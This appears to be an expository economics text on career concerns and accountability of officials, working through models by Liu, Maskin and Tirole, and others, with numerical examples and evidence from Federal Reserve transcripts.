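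Now suppose that the principal rules out the status quo, which nobody was choosing. The moderate reform becomes the least an official can do, so noncongruent officials will always choose it, while congruent officials who study the problem will choose it 80% of the time. If half of all officials are congruent, an official who chooses a moderate reform has a 44% probability of being congruent, so the principal will want to replace that official. An official who chooses a radical reform proves to be congruent and keeps the post. Study now has a one-in-five chance of bringing a gain of 4 from better policy and 2 from keeping the post, so it is worth up to 1.2.

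The same calculation for each set of options gives the following limits.

| Options open to the official | Highest cost at which a congruent official will study |
|---|---|
| All three, with the post at stake | 0.8 |
| All three, with no career at stake | 1.0 |
| Moderate or radical reform | 1.2 |
| Status quo or radical reform | 2.0 |
| Status quo or moderate reform | Will not study at any cost |

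Removing the moderate reform gives the adviser the strongest incentive to study in this example, but it rules out the policy that is right most often. With other numbers, removing the status quo can give the stronger incentive. Removing the radical reform is useless, because it leaves the safe choice in place and takes away the option that made study worthwhile.

If study costs 0.9, ruling out the status quo lowers a congruent official's average policy cost from 1.0 to 0.2. Officials with no career at stake would also study. Congruent ones would then choose perfectly, but noncongruent ones would always keep the status quo, at an average policy cost of 2.4. With equal numbers of each type, the average policy cost is 0.6 when the status quo is ruled out and 1.2 when officials have no career at stake. The ranking can reverse if the status quo is often right.

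Ruling out the status quo makes study possible but doesn't guarantee it. Liu finds that another equilibrium usually remains, in which every official makes a moderate reform without study and keeps the post. The principal is then no worse off than before, at least when there are only three options. With a wider range of reforms, officials may choose something more radical than conditions call for, and the restriction can do harm. Liu illustrates the argument with China's special economic zones but notes that location, investment and central support also mattered there.

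Limiting discretion can also be a response to timid managers. Englmaier, Filipi and Singh (2010), in *Incentives, Reputation and the Allocation of Authority*, study a manager who already has some information but can choose a "standard action" that reveals nothing about ability. If a failure would damage the manager's prospects more than a success would improve them, the manager plays safe. The principal then has to offer a larger bonus for success to get the manager to take risks, and so delegates less. If a success would change the manager's prospects more, concern for reputation makes the manager more willing to use the information, and the principal can delegate more. A principal who can make long-term promises can also offer successful managers more pay and authority later. Few ministries can offer such bonuses or make such promises.

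### Projects that display administrative skill

Some people build a reputation on carrying out decisions well. Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2008), in *Managers as Administrators*, give the example of a university dean, who may find it easy to see what a college needs but hard to get academics, staff and students to accept it. In their model, administrators know the problem and their own ability. They choose between a complex change, which able administrators are more likely to complete, and a trivial one, which anyone can make equally well. The board sees the choice and whether it succeeds, but doesn't know whether the problem called for a complex change.

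The board wants complex changes for complex problems and trivial changes for trivial ones. Dasgupta and Sarafidis prove that administrators who care only about reputation will not always choose this way. Suppose that half of administrators are able, and that a complex change to solve a complex problem succeeds 80% of the time if the administrator is able and 40% of the time if not. If everyone did what the board wanted, a success would raise the probability that an administrator is able to 67%, and a failure would lower it to 25%. This probability is the administrator's reputation. After a complex change, able administrators could expect a reputation of 58% on average, and less able ones 42%. A trivial change would leave it at 50%, so less able administrators would choose a trivial change even when the problem was complex.

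In any equilibrium without randomisation, either all administrators make complex changes whatever the problem, or all make trivial ones. Each pattern persists because the board believes that anyone who departs from it must be less able. Administrators may therefore take on complex projects needlessly or avoid them when they are necessary, and the model does not predict which. Dasgupta and Sarafidis quote complaints about American college presidents whose visions exceeded their resources, and about British civil servants too afraid of failure to innovate, and accept that both fit the model equally well.

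The distortion depends on administrators knowing something about their own ability. If they knew nothing, their expected reputation would be 50% whether they chose a complex change or a trivial one, so they would have no reason to avoid the right choice. The distortion arises even though the board sees results, because results in this model mainly reflect ability. Administrators cannot raise the chance of success by working harder, unlike in models that add implementation effort.

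### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

An accident of record-keeping let economists test some of these ideas on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. The committee has nineteen members when every seat is filled, and twelve of them vote at any one time. Under Alan Greenspan, its chairman from 1987 to 2006, it rarely if ever adopted a policy that he opposed, so the other members were in effect his advisers.

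Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too. Greenspan had warned that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

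Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the change to test whether publicity discourages disagreement. Official votes understate disagreement because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. In the Greenspan years, they dissented in about 7.5% of official votes but disagreed in about 30% of discussions of the short-term interest rate. Meade and Stasavage therefore recorded whether members spoke against Greenspan's proposals in 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members became less willing to speak against them after 1993. The working-paper version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports a change in dissent on both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's signal about future policy.

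Comparing the years before and after 1993 can mislead, because the economy also changed and members may have had less to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, therefore compared members with one another. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability than about a veteran's, so publicity should affect newcomers more. The study follows the nineteen people who were on the committee when the news broke, from four years before to four years after. It controls for anything that affected all members at a given meeting.

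The study also separates two parts of each meeting. Members first gave their views on the economy, which they could prepare over several weeks. After Greenspan had spoken, they discussed what to do about interest rates and had to react on the spot. Hansen and colleagues expected preparation to show up mainly in the first part and conformity in the second. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a statistical method to sort each member's words into topics.

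After 1993, members used on average 53% more numbers in the first part and 45% more in the second. In the second part they also spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, which suggests longer speeches and less debate. The next table compares newcomers with colleagues with twenty more years of Fed experience. Each figure shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

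| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data | +24% | +6% (not significant) |
| Statements made | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics than veterans in the first part and a narrower one in the second. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made newcomers both prepare more and conform more. The direct effect on dissent is small, about three percentage points, and comes from a prediction based on the topics members discussed. When the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The large falls in statements and questions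 are stronger evidence that newcomers withdrew from the debate.

The evidence on preparation has a weakness too. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the first part again appeared to rise by 48% relative to veterans', although the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. Hansen and colleagues regard it as noise, and the measure of time spent on data moved in the opposite direction in the same check. Still, finding an effect of the same size before the real change makes the rise in numbers less convincing. Numbers are also an indirect measure of work, since a member who expects outsiders to read the transcript may quote more of them without studying harder.

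To weigh preparation against conformity, the study measures how well each member's topics predict what others later discuss. Newcomers became more influential relative to veterans after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers take this as a sign that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity, but they do not claim that monetary policy improved.

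In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) come closer to that question. They fit a model of the committee to its discussions from 1970 to 2008 and estimate how often members recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. Publicity improved recommendations overall, though it made them worse in booms while making them better in recessions. The main reason in their model is that members hid their policy biases to look competent and impartial. They doubt that effort is the main issue at the Fed, where members have large staffs and the decisions matter a great deal. Their estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that some members always know the state of the economy and vote accordingly, but the estimates show that publicity could have improved advice without making anyone work harder.

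Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing the parts of a meeting that reward preparation and keeping private the parts that need open debate. They point to the Bank of England, whose rate-setters in practice debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day eight years after each meeting, but not transcripts of the first day.

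The effort in these studies is gathering information before a decision. The members choose an interest rate, and staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York carry out that choice by trading in financial markets. The 1993 change revealed only what each member had said, and left results as visible as before. The transcripts therefore cannot show whether an official who has chosen a reform will work harder at it when promotion depends on its success.

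## An official who chooses a reform and must carry it out

Unlike a member of the Fed's committee, Liu's careerist official must choose a policy and then make it succeed. Liu works out how the official behaves when the principal sees only the decision, when the principal also sees the result, and when the principal sees the effort too.

### Players, timing and payoffs

The official either reforms or keeps the status quo. A reform is good with probability φ and bad otherwise. The official knows which it is, but the principal does not. A bad reform fails however hard the official works on it. A good one succeeds with probability e, where e is the official's implementation effort. This effort lowers the official's payoff by e²/λ.

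A share π of officials are congruent. They and the principal gain v from a successful reform, lose v from a failed one and get 0 from the status quo. Noncongruent officials lose v from any reform, whether or not it succeeds. Keeping the post is worth R to either type. If the principal replaces the official, the successor is also congruent with probability π. The principal also gains α if the person who ends up in the post is congruent.

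The official learns whether the reform is good and then chooses a policy. An official who chooses the reform also chooses how much effort to put into carrying it out. After the result appears, the principal decides whether to keep the official.

This section's example uses v = 1, λ = 0.25, R = 5 and φ = 0.5. It also sets α = 0 to keep the totals simple, but α is best read as a very small positive number, so that the principal still prefers a congruent official when nothing else is at stake.

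Liu assumes that R is at least 2√(v/λ), which is 4 in the example. With a smaller reward, noncongruent officials would not attempt every good reform. Liu also assumes that λ(v + R/2) is at most 1, because effort is a probability.

Under these assumptions, nobody reforms for the sake of the policy alone. A congruent official with a good reform and no career at stake would choose e to maximise

(2e − 1)v − e²/λ.

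The best effort is λv, or 0.25, which leaves the official with a payoff of −0.75, compared with 0 under the status quo. In an earlier version of the model, *Accountability and Motivation* (Liu 2020), congruent officials would carry out a good reform even without a career reason to do so. Effort could take only three values, and the lowest did not reduce the official's payoff but still gave a good reform some chance of success, as when a new governor benefits from a predecessor's work.

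### When the principal sees only the decision

When the principal observes only the decision, every official reforms and keeps the post. A noncongruent official loses 1 from the reform but keeps a post worth 5. The principal would replace an official who kept the status quo. Congruent officials with a good reform have the least to gain from keeping the status quo, so the principal would rule them out. If half of all officials are congruent, this official would then be congruent with probability one third, and the principal would prefer a replacement, who is congruent with probability one half.

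The decision alone secures the post, so only an interest in the policy itself can motivate effort. A congruent official with a good reform makes an effort of 0.25, and everyone else makes none. The principal's average payoff is 0.25π − 1, which is −0.75 even if every official is congruent.

The principal would be better off if nobody ever reformed, which would give the principal 0. This is also an equilibrium, whatever the principal can observe, because no official gains by reforming if all officials keep the status quo and all keep their posts. Liu sets this equilibrium aside because it hides the effect of observation. Decision-only observation comes last in Liu's ranking partly because this equilibrium is excluded.

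### When the principal also sees the result

Under outcome observation, the principal keeps an official who reforms successfully and replaces everyone else. A noncongruent official with a good reform then works exactly as hard as one who cares only about the post, with an effort of λR/2, or 0.625, because the loss of v doesn't depend on effort. A congruent official also wants the reform to succeed and maximises

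e(R + 2v) − v − e²/λ,

which gives e = λ(v + R/2), or 0.875. The noncongruent official can expect 0.56 from reforming and the congruent one 2.06, so both prefer it to the status quo. Neither attempts a bad reform, since it would fail, cost them 1 and lose them the post anyway.

This rule is credible because congruent officials succeed more often. If half of all officials are congruent, the probability that an official is congruent rises to 58% after a success and falls to 25% after a failure.

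However, officials who rightly keep the status quo also lose their posts. Both types keep it when the reform is bad, so the principal learns nothing about an official's type and is indifferent between keeping and replacing them. The principal must replace them for the equilibrium to hold. If they kept their posts, the status quo would be worth 5 to any official, more than either type can expect from a reform, and nobody would reform. The principal therefore gets the right decision every time by replacing half of the officials who make it. The average payoff is 0.25π + 0.125.

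This works so well only if the post is valuable. With R at 3 instead of 5, noncongruent officials would no longer attempt a good reform if every failure cost them the post. Liu finds that the principal must then keep some of those who fail, about 22% in this case. Congruent officials lower their effort to 0.54. Noncongruent ones attempt only 65% of good reforms and make an effort of 0.29, so most of their reforms fail. The principal would be better off with the status quo unless at least about three quarters of officials are congruent.

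### When the principal sees the effort too

Under full observation, a congruent official with a good reform can prove to be congruent by working harder than anyone else would find worthwhile. Another official who reformed with effort e just to keep the post would end up with

R − v − e²/λ.

This falls to zero at e = √(λ(R − v)), which is 1 in the example. The congruent official makes exactly this effort and keeps the post, while all the others keep the status quo and lose theirs. Liu calls this equilibrium semi-responsive, but it is easier to think of it as separating, since the congruent official acts differently from the rest.

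The effort lowers the congruent official's payoff by 4. With the value of the post and the successful reform included, the official's total payoff is 2, slightly less than under outcome observation.

Results no longer affect anyone's career, because the principal will keep an official who has proved congruence through effort, even if the reform fails. In the terms of Holmström's theorem, the result is uninformative about the official's type once the principal has seen the choice and the effort.

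Liu confirms this with a case in which the principal sees the decision and the effort but not the result. The official behaves exactly as if the principal also saw the result. An inspection halfway through a reform could therefore replace a final evaluation without changing the official's career incentives.

The following table compares the three cases. Efforts are for officials who reform.

| | Decision-only | Outcome | Full observation, separating |
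|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent official, good reform | Reforms, effort 0.25 | Reforms, effort 0.875 | Reforms, effort 1 |
| Noncongruent official, good reform | Reforms, effort 0 | Reforms, effort 0.625 | Keeps the status quo |
| Either official, bad reform | Reforms, effort 0 | Keeps the status quo | Keeps the status quo |
| Who keeps the post | Everyone | Those whose reform succeeds | Those who make the effort |
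| Principal's average payoff | 0.25π − 1 | 0.25π + 0.125 | 0.5π |

A post can also be too valuable for effort to separate the types. Liu's assumptions allow R to be as high as 6 in this example. At that value, a noncongruent official who worked at full effort for the post would lose 4 from the effort and 1 on the policy, and still come out ahead by 1. A congruent official cannot work any harder than that, so the separating equilibrium breaks down once R exceeds v + 1/λ, which is 5 here.

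### Whether watching effort gets more work done

Full observation gives the principal 0.5π and outcome observation gives 0.25π + 0.125, so full observation is better only if more than half of officials are congruent. Congruent officials work harder under full observation, but noncongruent ones carry out no reforms. Under outcome observation, noncongruent officials also carry out good reforms, and 62.5% of these succeed.

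The comparison changes if the principal cares who holds the post afterwards. Suppose 40% of officials are congruent. After the principal's decision, the person in the post is congruent 43% of the time under outcome observation and 52% of the time under full observation. Outcome observation has the better policy payoff, 0.225 against 0.2, but a principal whose weight on selection, α, is above about 0.28 would prefer full observation.

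Full observation doesn't always make even congruent officials work harder. If λ is 0.36 and R is 3.4, a congruent official exerts effort of 0.972 under outcome observation and about 0.93 under full observation. With v and φ unchanged, outcome observation then gives the principal the higher policy payoff regardless of the share of congruent officials.

In general, full observation gets more effort from a congruent official if

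√(λ(R − v)) > λ(v + R/2).

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

(λ/4)R² − (1 − λv)R + v(1 + λv) < 0.

This is possible only if λv is below 1/3, and R must then lie between the two values

2[1 − λv ± √(1 − 3λv)] / λ.

With λ = 0.25 and v = 1, these limits are 2 and 10. Liu's other assumptions already restrict R to between 4 and 6, so the limits exclude none of those values. The same is true whenever λv is below about 0.33. In practice, the comparison depends almost entirely on λv, the effort that a congruent official makes for the sake of the policy alone. The principal can get more by watching the work if that effort is less than about a third of the maximum, and by rewarding results if it is more.

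This happens because the two kinds of incentive respond differently when effort becomes easier. Under outcome observation, an official's effort rises in proportion to λ, so making effort twice as easy doubles it. Under full observation, the official works just hard enough to deter imitators. When effort becomes easier, imitators can exert more of it too, so the official must work harder to deter them, but the effort required rises only with the square root of λ.

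The even balance in the main example does not hold when the post is worth 3. Under full observation, congruent officials then exert an effort of 0.71, compared with 0.54 under outcome observation, and noncongruent officials no longer launch reforms that mostly fail. The principal does better under full observation for any value of π.

Liu's assumption that every official starts with the same reputation also matters. Loss and Renucci (2021), in *Promotions, managerial project choice, and implementation effort*, study managers who seek promotion and choose both a project and how hard to work on it. They find that managers with very good or very bad reputations put in too little effort, however attractive the promotion, and that projects which reveal more about a manager's ability can lead to less effort. In Liu's example, if the principal initially thought an official 80% likely to be congruent,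 that likelihood would still be 57% after a failure. If the average replacement were 50% likely to be congruent, the principal would want to keep the official, who would then have less to fear from failing.

### When everyone works to the same standard

Besides the separating equilibrium, full observation allows equilibria in which all officials reform with the same effort, whether or not they are congruent and whether or not the reform is good, and all keep their posts. Liu finds that this common effort can be anything from λv to √(λ(R − v)), which is 0.25 to 1 in the example.

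Each of these standards can sustain itself. If an official makes less effort than the standard, the principal takes this as a sign of little interest in the reform and replaces the official. More effort would look good, but an official who meets the standard is already sure of the post and has no career reason to exceed it. A standard below 0.25 could not last, because a congruent official with a good reform would want to do more for the sake of the policy. Above 1, noncongruent officials would rather lose the post than make the effort.

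A principal who sees everyone working hard may still do poorly, because officials work just as hard on reforms they know will fail. At the highest standard, an official with a bad reform loses 4 in payoff on work that cannot achieve anything. If the common effort is e, the principal's average payoff is e − 1, so it ranges from −0.75 to 0. Even in the best of these equilibria, the principal does worse than under outcome observation and doesn't learn which officials are congruent.

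If nearly all reforms are good, however, the principal does better in this kind of equilibrium than with outcome observation. With φ at 0.9 and full effort, the principal gets 0.8 in this equilibrium, while outcome observation gives 0.45π + 0.225, which is at most 0.675. Wasted effort and bad decisions matter less when few reforms are bad.

The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur, because both kinds survive its refinement, which rules out implausible beliefs about unexpected actions. They would not coexist if the value of the post, R, were below v + λv², or 1.25, but Liu's minimum for R is well above that. Full observation is therefore risky for the principal. If 80% of officials are congruent, it gives the principal 0.4 in the separating equilibrium and at most 0 when everyone reforms, while outcome observation gives 0.325. Even if the payoff when everyone reforms were 0,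 the principal would have to be more than 81% confident of separation to choose full observation.

Liu also considers a stronger disagreement between officials and the public. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, assume that a noncongruent official wants the opposite of what the public does. Liu adapts this by having noncongruent officials gain from a failed reform and lose from a successful one. Effort is either low or complete. Liu concludes that reform occurs only under outcome observation. Under decision-only or full observation, nobody reforms because the principal would assume that anyone who did wanted the reform to fail.

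The conclusion about full observation seems doubtful. A bad reform cannot succeed, so a principal who sees full effort followed by success knows that the reform was good. A noncongruent official would have lost by making such a reform succeed, so the principal would naturally infer that the official is congruent. If the principal drew that inference, congruent officials would carry out good reforms, and inaction would not last. The case for observing outcomes is more convincing in Liu's main model.

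### Accountable and unaccountable officials

The officials discussed so far could all lose their posts. Maskin and Tirole call such officials politicians and compare them with judges, who cannot lose their posts. Their model has two periods, with a decision in each, and the public does not see the result of the first decision before the election.

If politicians value re-election more than getting the first decision right, they always choose the popular policy in the first period. Suppose that the popular policy is right 60% of the time and that 70% of officials are congruent. A politician then makes the right decision 60% of the time in the first period and 70% in the second, when no election remains, for an average total of 1.3 right decisions. Judges follow their own preferences in both periods and average 1.4, while referendums would average 1.2. A politician who panders always does worse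 than the better of the two alternatives, judges or referendums, unless they are equally good.

Judges also have more reason than politicians to find out which policy is right. Suppose that making the preferred choice is worth 1 to an official and that learning which choice that is lowers the official's payoff by 0.3. The popular policy is right 60% of the time, so information improves the choice in the other 40%. The information is therefore worth 0.4 to a judge, who acquires it. But a congruent politician who learns that the unpopular policy is right must either ignore the information or lose the election. If the politician values the next period at 0.9 of this one, acting on the information risks a second term worth 0.63. The politician therefore prefers not to know, even if office brings no perks. Maskin and Tirole recommend giving technical decisions to judges for this reason.

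In models where the right policy always works, officials have nothing to do after making the decision. In Liu's model, an official with no career at stake never reforms and gives the principal a policy payoff of 0. An accountable official gives 0.25π + 0.125 when the principal observes the outcome. Liu proves that accountable officials are better for the principal whenever λR is at least 1. Under this condition, even noncongruent officials succeed with at least half of the good reforms they attempt, so the principal does not lose by letting them try.

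Accountability can harm the principal if effort is harder for officials. If λ is 0.16 and the other numbers are unchanged, congruent officials succeed with 56% of good reforms and noncongruent officials with 40%. The principal loses on average from noncongruent officials, and prefers unaccountable officials if fewer than 62.5% of officials are congruent.

Liu's result also depends on comparing unaccountable officials with accountable ones whose outcomes the principal observes. If the principal sees only decisions, accountable officials reform whether or not it makes sense, and an official who never reforms is better. Maskin and Tirole similarly consider judges most useful when voters are slow to learn whether a decision was right. They also favour judges when a majority could seriously harm a minority, a danger that Liu's model omits because it has only one principal.

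The comparison may look unfair to unaccountable officials because Liu assumes they would never reform. In Liu's earlier version, congruent officials would reform without a career reason. The later paper allows for this by making the status quo worse. If the status quo is worth −0.8 instead of 0, an unaccountable congruent official carries out a good reform with an effort of 0.25, and the principal gets −0.5 on average. An accountable one still makes an effort of 0.875, and the principal gets 0.75. Accountability keeps its advantage because it affects how hard the official works as well as whether the official reforms. But officials in both versions already know whether the reform is good. If they had to find out, Maskin and Tirole's argument about information would count against accountability.

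### Elections and professional reputations

Many unelected officials do have careers to protect. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, by Alesina and Tabellini, compares politicians, who want to win the next election, with senior bureaucrats such as central bankers, who want their professional peers to think they are talented. In the model, an official's result is the sum of talent, effort and noise, and officials choose their effort before they know their own talent. To be re-elected, a politician needs a result better than voters expect from a replacement, while a bureaucrat gains from every improvement in perceived talent, much like Holmström's manager.

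If office and reputation each have a value of 1, the bureaucrat's marginal benefit of effort is the variance of talent divided by the total variance, as it is for a manager with career concerns. The politician's marginal benefit is about 0.4 divided by the square root of the total variance.

With a noise variance of 1, raising the talent variance from 0.1 to 1 increases the bureaucrat's incentive from 0.09 to 0.50 and reduces the politician's from 0.38 to 0.28. When talent varies more, a good result is stronger evidence of the bureaucrat's talent, but a politician's extra effort is less likely to decide the election. More noise weakens both incentives.

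The levels depend on what office and reputation are worth, so the direction of change is more useful. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit tasks for which the necessary ability is rare or uncertain, while politicians suit tasks that mostly need effort. They point to Britain, where politicians set the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it. They admit that the match is imperfect, because politicians usually run foreign policy even though it also demands uncertain abilities.

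The comparison also depends on who benefits from the work. Suppose a politician can divide the result among three voters and needs two votes to win. The politician gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. These two voters know they will do well if the politician stays, but cannot be sure a challenger would favour them, so they are willing to re-elect someone who has achieved less, and the politician can work less hard. A bureaucrat whose peers look only at the total can't reduce effort in this way. Voters who don't mind risk would therefore prefer a bureaucrat with instructions to divide the result equally, but politicians would rather keep such tasks for themselves.

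Reforms often involve several tasks, including winning over the people who stand to lose. In their sequel *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) study such cases and find that politicians are better when policies need to change with the public's wishes or when losers need compensation, while bureaucrats are better when politicians would be too short-sighted or when vested interests have a lot at stake. A reform that takes years to pay off and creates many losers has features of both cases, and someone who is good at carrying it out may not be good at getting people to accept it.

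## The same official when unsure whether the reform is sound

When the principal in Liu's model observes outcomes, she keeps officials whose reforms succeed and dismisses everyone else. No contract enforces this rule. She has good reason to dismiss an official whose reform failed, because failure suggests the official is noncongruent, but much less reason to dismiss one who kept the status quo.

### A tie that the rule depends on

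When the principal sees the status quo, the principal's belief stays at exactly π, so the principal is indifferent between keeping and dismissing the official. But reform depends on which the principal chooses. In the main example, a congruent official with a good reform can expect a payoff of about 2.06 from carrying it out, but would get 5 for doing nothing if the principal kept officials who did nothing.

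*Accountability and Motivation* (Liu) says openly that the principal "can choose not to promote" an official who keeps the status quo, and does so to deter noncongruent officials from keeping it when the reform is good. Deterrence is a good reason to announce the rule beforehand, but not to apply it once the official has chosen.

The rule can still work if the principal is slightly lenient. If the principal keeps a share s of the officials who do nothing, inaction is worth 5s. Noncongruent officials can expect 0.56 from a good reform, so they will still attempt it if s is below about 11%. If s is between 11% and 41%, only congruent officials reform. Choosing the status quo is then a bad sign about an official, and the principal will want to dismiss everyone who chose it. Above 41%, nobody reforms.

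A small cost of replacing officials could do more damage. Suppose that recruiting and training a successor costs the principal k, and that half of all officials are congruent. Keeping the status quo counts most heavily against an official when noncongruent officials never reform, and even then the official who kept it is congruent with probability one third. Dismissing that official therefore raises the chance of having a congruent one by at most one sixth, which is worth at most α/6 to the principal. If k is larger than that, the principal keeps everyone who does nothing, and reform stops. The main example treats α as close to zero, so a very small k would be enough to stop reform.

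Removing the status quo from the official's options, as Liu does in *Constraining to Motivate*, would avoid the tie. But in that model the official can still choose a moderate reform. Here, officials would have to launch bad reforms as well as good ones, and the principal's average payoff would be 0.25π − 0.375. This is negative even if every official is congruent, so the principal would do better with no reform.

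### An official who has only a signal

The tie disappears in Liu's (2020) earlier model in *Delegated Career*, where officials are unsure whether a reform is good. In the July 2021 version, the official receives a signal that is correct with probability p. A successful reform is worth 1 to the principal and to congruent officials, a failed one is worth 0, and the status quo is worth d. Noncongruent officials get d from the status quo and 0 from any reform. Effort e lowers the official's payoff by e²/(2λ). As before, a bad reform always fails, a good one succeeds with probability e, and the post is worth R.

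Suppose that 90% of reforms are good and the signal is correct 80% of the time. After a good signal, the probability that the reform is good, μ₊, is 97%. After a bad signal, that probability, μ₋, is still 69%, because so few reforms are bad. The official receives a good signal with probability P(g) = 74% and a bad one with probability P(b) = 26%.

If the principal keeps only those who succeed, a congruent official who thinks the reform is good with probability μ will choose effort to maximise

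μe(1 + R) − e²/(2λ).

The best effort is λμ(1 + R), which gives the official an expected payoff of λμ²(1 + R)²/2. A noncongruent official works only for the post, so the best effort is λμR and the expected payoff is λμ²R²/2. Each official will reform if their own expected payoff is higher than d.

With λ = 0.5, R = 1 and d = 0.16, a congruent official expects 0.95 from reforming after a good signal and 0.48 after a bad one, so they always reform. A noncongruent official expects 0.24 and 0.12 respectively, so they reform only after a good signal. An official who keeps the status quo must therefore be noncongruent, which gives the principal a clear reason to dismiss them.

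But failure is now harder to interpret. Congruent officials work harder, which makes any given reform less likely to fail. They also attempt reforms that noncongruent officials avoid, including some with poor prospects, so they have more chances to fail.

### The informativeness condition

The principal wants to dismiss officials after a failure only if congruent officials fail no more often than noncongruent ones. Liu calls this the informativeness condition, and it can be worked out by counting reforms and successes.

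Congruent officials always reform, while noncongruent officials reform with probability P(g), a difference of P(b). These extra reforms do not produce extra failures overall if congruent officials also have at least as many extra successes.

After a good signal, congruent officials make an effort of λμ₊(1 + R) and noncongruent officials make an effort of λμ₊R. The gap is λμ₊, and a reform succeeds only if it is good, so the gap produces extra successes with probability λμ₊². After a bad signal only congruent officials reform, and they succeed with probability λ(1 + R)μ₋². Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the condition

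P(b) ≤ λP(g)μ₊² + λ(1 + R)P(b)μ₋².

In the example, the left side is 0.26 and the right side is about 0.47, so the condition holds. If half of all officials are congruent, the probability that an official is congruent rises to 70% after a success and falls to 31% after a failure. The principal will want to keep those who succeed and dismiss those who fail, as the rule requires.

Now suppose that only half of all reforms are good, with p still at 0.8, and set λ = 1/3, R = 2 and d = 0.05. After a bad signal, congruent officials still reform, although the reform has only a 20% chance of being good, and noncongruent officials still keep the status quo. The left side of the condition is 0.5 and the right side is about 0.13, so the condition fails.

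| | Congruent, first example | Noncongruent, first example | Congruent, second example | Noncongruent, second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms and succeeds | 83% | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| Reforms and fails | 17% | 39% | 66% | 29% |
| Keeps the status quo | 0% | 26% | 0% | 50% |

In the second example, congruent officials fail more than twice as often as noncongruent ones. If the two types are equally common, an official who has failed has a 70% chance of being congruent, compared with 61% for one who has succeeded. The principal would rather keep an official who failed than look for a new one, and so will not carry out the threat of replacement on which the official's effort depends.

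Here the principal cannot see effort, and forgives a failure because congruent officials are more willing to take risks. Under full observation, the principal instead ignores a failure because the official's effort has already proved congruence.

*Accountability and Motivation* avoids the problem through its assumptions. Its officials know whether a reform is good, and congruent ones work hard enough to guarantee success when they expect a reward for it, so a failure proves that an official is noncongruent. Liu adds that similar results hold "under benign conditions" when officials are less well informed, but in the 2021 model the condition can be hard to meet.

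### How much depends on the status quo

The value of the status quo doesn't appear in the condition, but it determines which officials reform after a bad signal. The next table changes only d from the second example. It starts from the assumption that the principal dismisses everyone whose reform does not succeed, and shows whether the principal would want to do so.

| Value of the status quo, d | Who reforms after a bad signal | Chance that an official who failed is congruent | Does the principal want to follow the rule? |
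|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.027 | Both types | 46% | Yes |
| 0.027 to 0.06 | Congruent officials only | 70% | No, failure is good news |
| 0.06 to 0.43 | Neither type | 39% | After failure, yes; after the status quo, there is a tie |

When the status quo is poor enough, both types attempt the same reforms, and congruent officials fail less often because they work harder. When the status quo is better, both types keep it after a bad signal, and the principal is again indifferent between keeping and replacing the official. In the 2021 version, Liu assumes that an indifferent principal keeps the official. An official who did nothing would then be sure of the post, which is worth far more than any reform, so officials would not stick to the behaviour in the last row. The later model works only if an indifferent principal replaces the official.

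In the middle row, the principal cannot keep every official who fails either. If reforming were enough to keep the post, noncongruent officials would reform after every signal and make no effort. They would always fail, so failure would again be evidence that an official is noncongruent, and the principal would want to dismiss those who failed.

The principal may have a way out by forgiving some failures and not others. With d at 0.05, forgiving about 1.2% of failures makes noncongruent officials indifferent between reform and the status quo after a bad signal. If they then reform in about 77% of such cases, both types fail equally often, which leaves the principal indifferent about dismissing those who fail. Effort hardly changes, so the loss from failing the informativeness condition may be small. However, this relies on another tie, and Liu's assumption that the principal always keeps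 an official when indifferent rules it out. Officials must also believe that the principal forgives about one failure in eighty, which seems hard for any ministry to achieve.

A principal who could commit to a rule would avoid these difficulties. Liu finds that such a principal would best motivate the official by making the post depend on the result. A principal who cannot commit will want to do the same when the informativeness condition holds.

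### When the condition is easier to meet

The condition is easier to meet when more reforms are good, because bad signals are rarer and reforms attempted after a bad signal are more likely to succeed. In the first example, the condition holds only if at least about 76% of reforms are good. If good and bad reforms are equally common, it cannot hold for any values of λ and R that keep effort at or below 1. Congruent officials then attempt twice as many reforms as noncongruent ones, and even the highest possible effort cannot make up for the additional failures.

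Cheaper effort also helps. A larger λ makes both types work harder, but the gap between their success rates grows in proportion to it.

A more valuable post (a larger R) helps make failure bad news about the official. After a good signal, raising R increases both types' effort by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. After a bad signal, only congruent officials work on a reform, so a larger R raises only their success rate. If R is large enough, noncongruent officials also reform after bad signals. Both types then attempt the same reforms, and failure is bad news whether or not the original inequality holds.

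More accurate signals have two opposing effects. When most reforms are good, greater accuracy means fewer bad signals, so there are fewer reforms that only congruent officials attempt. But those reforms are also less likely to succeed. In the first example, the drop in their number has the stronger effect, and the condition becomes easier to meet as p rises from 0.75 to 0.85.

### Posts that are worth less

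In the later model, where officials know whether a reform is good, the principal also forgives some failures. When the post is worth 3 instead of 5, the principal keeps about 22% of the officials who fail. The reasoning is similar to the reasoning for the middle row of the table.

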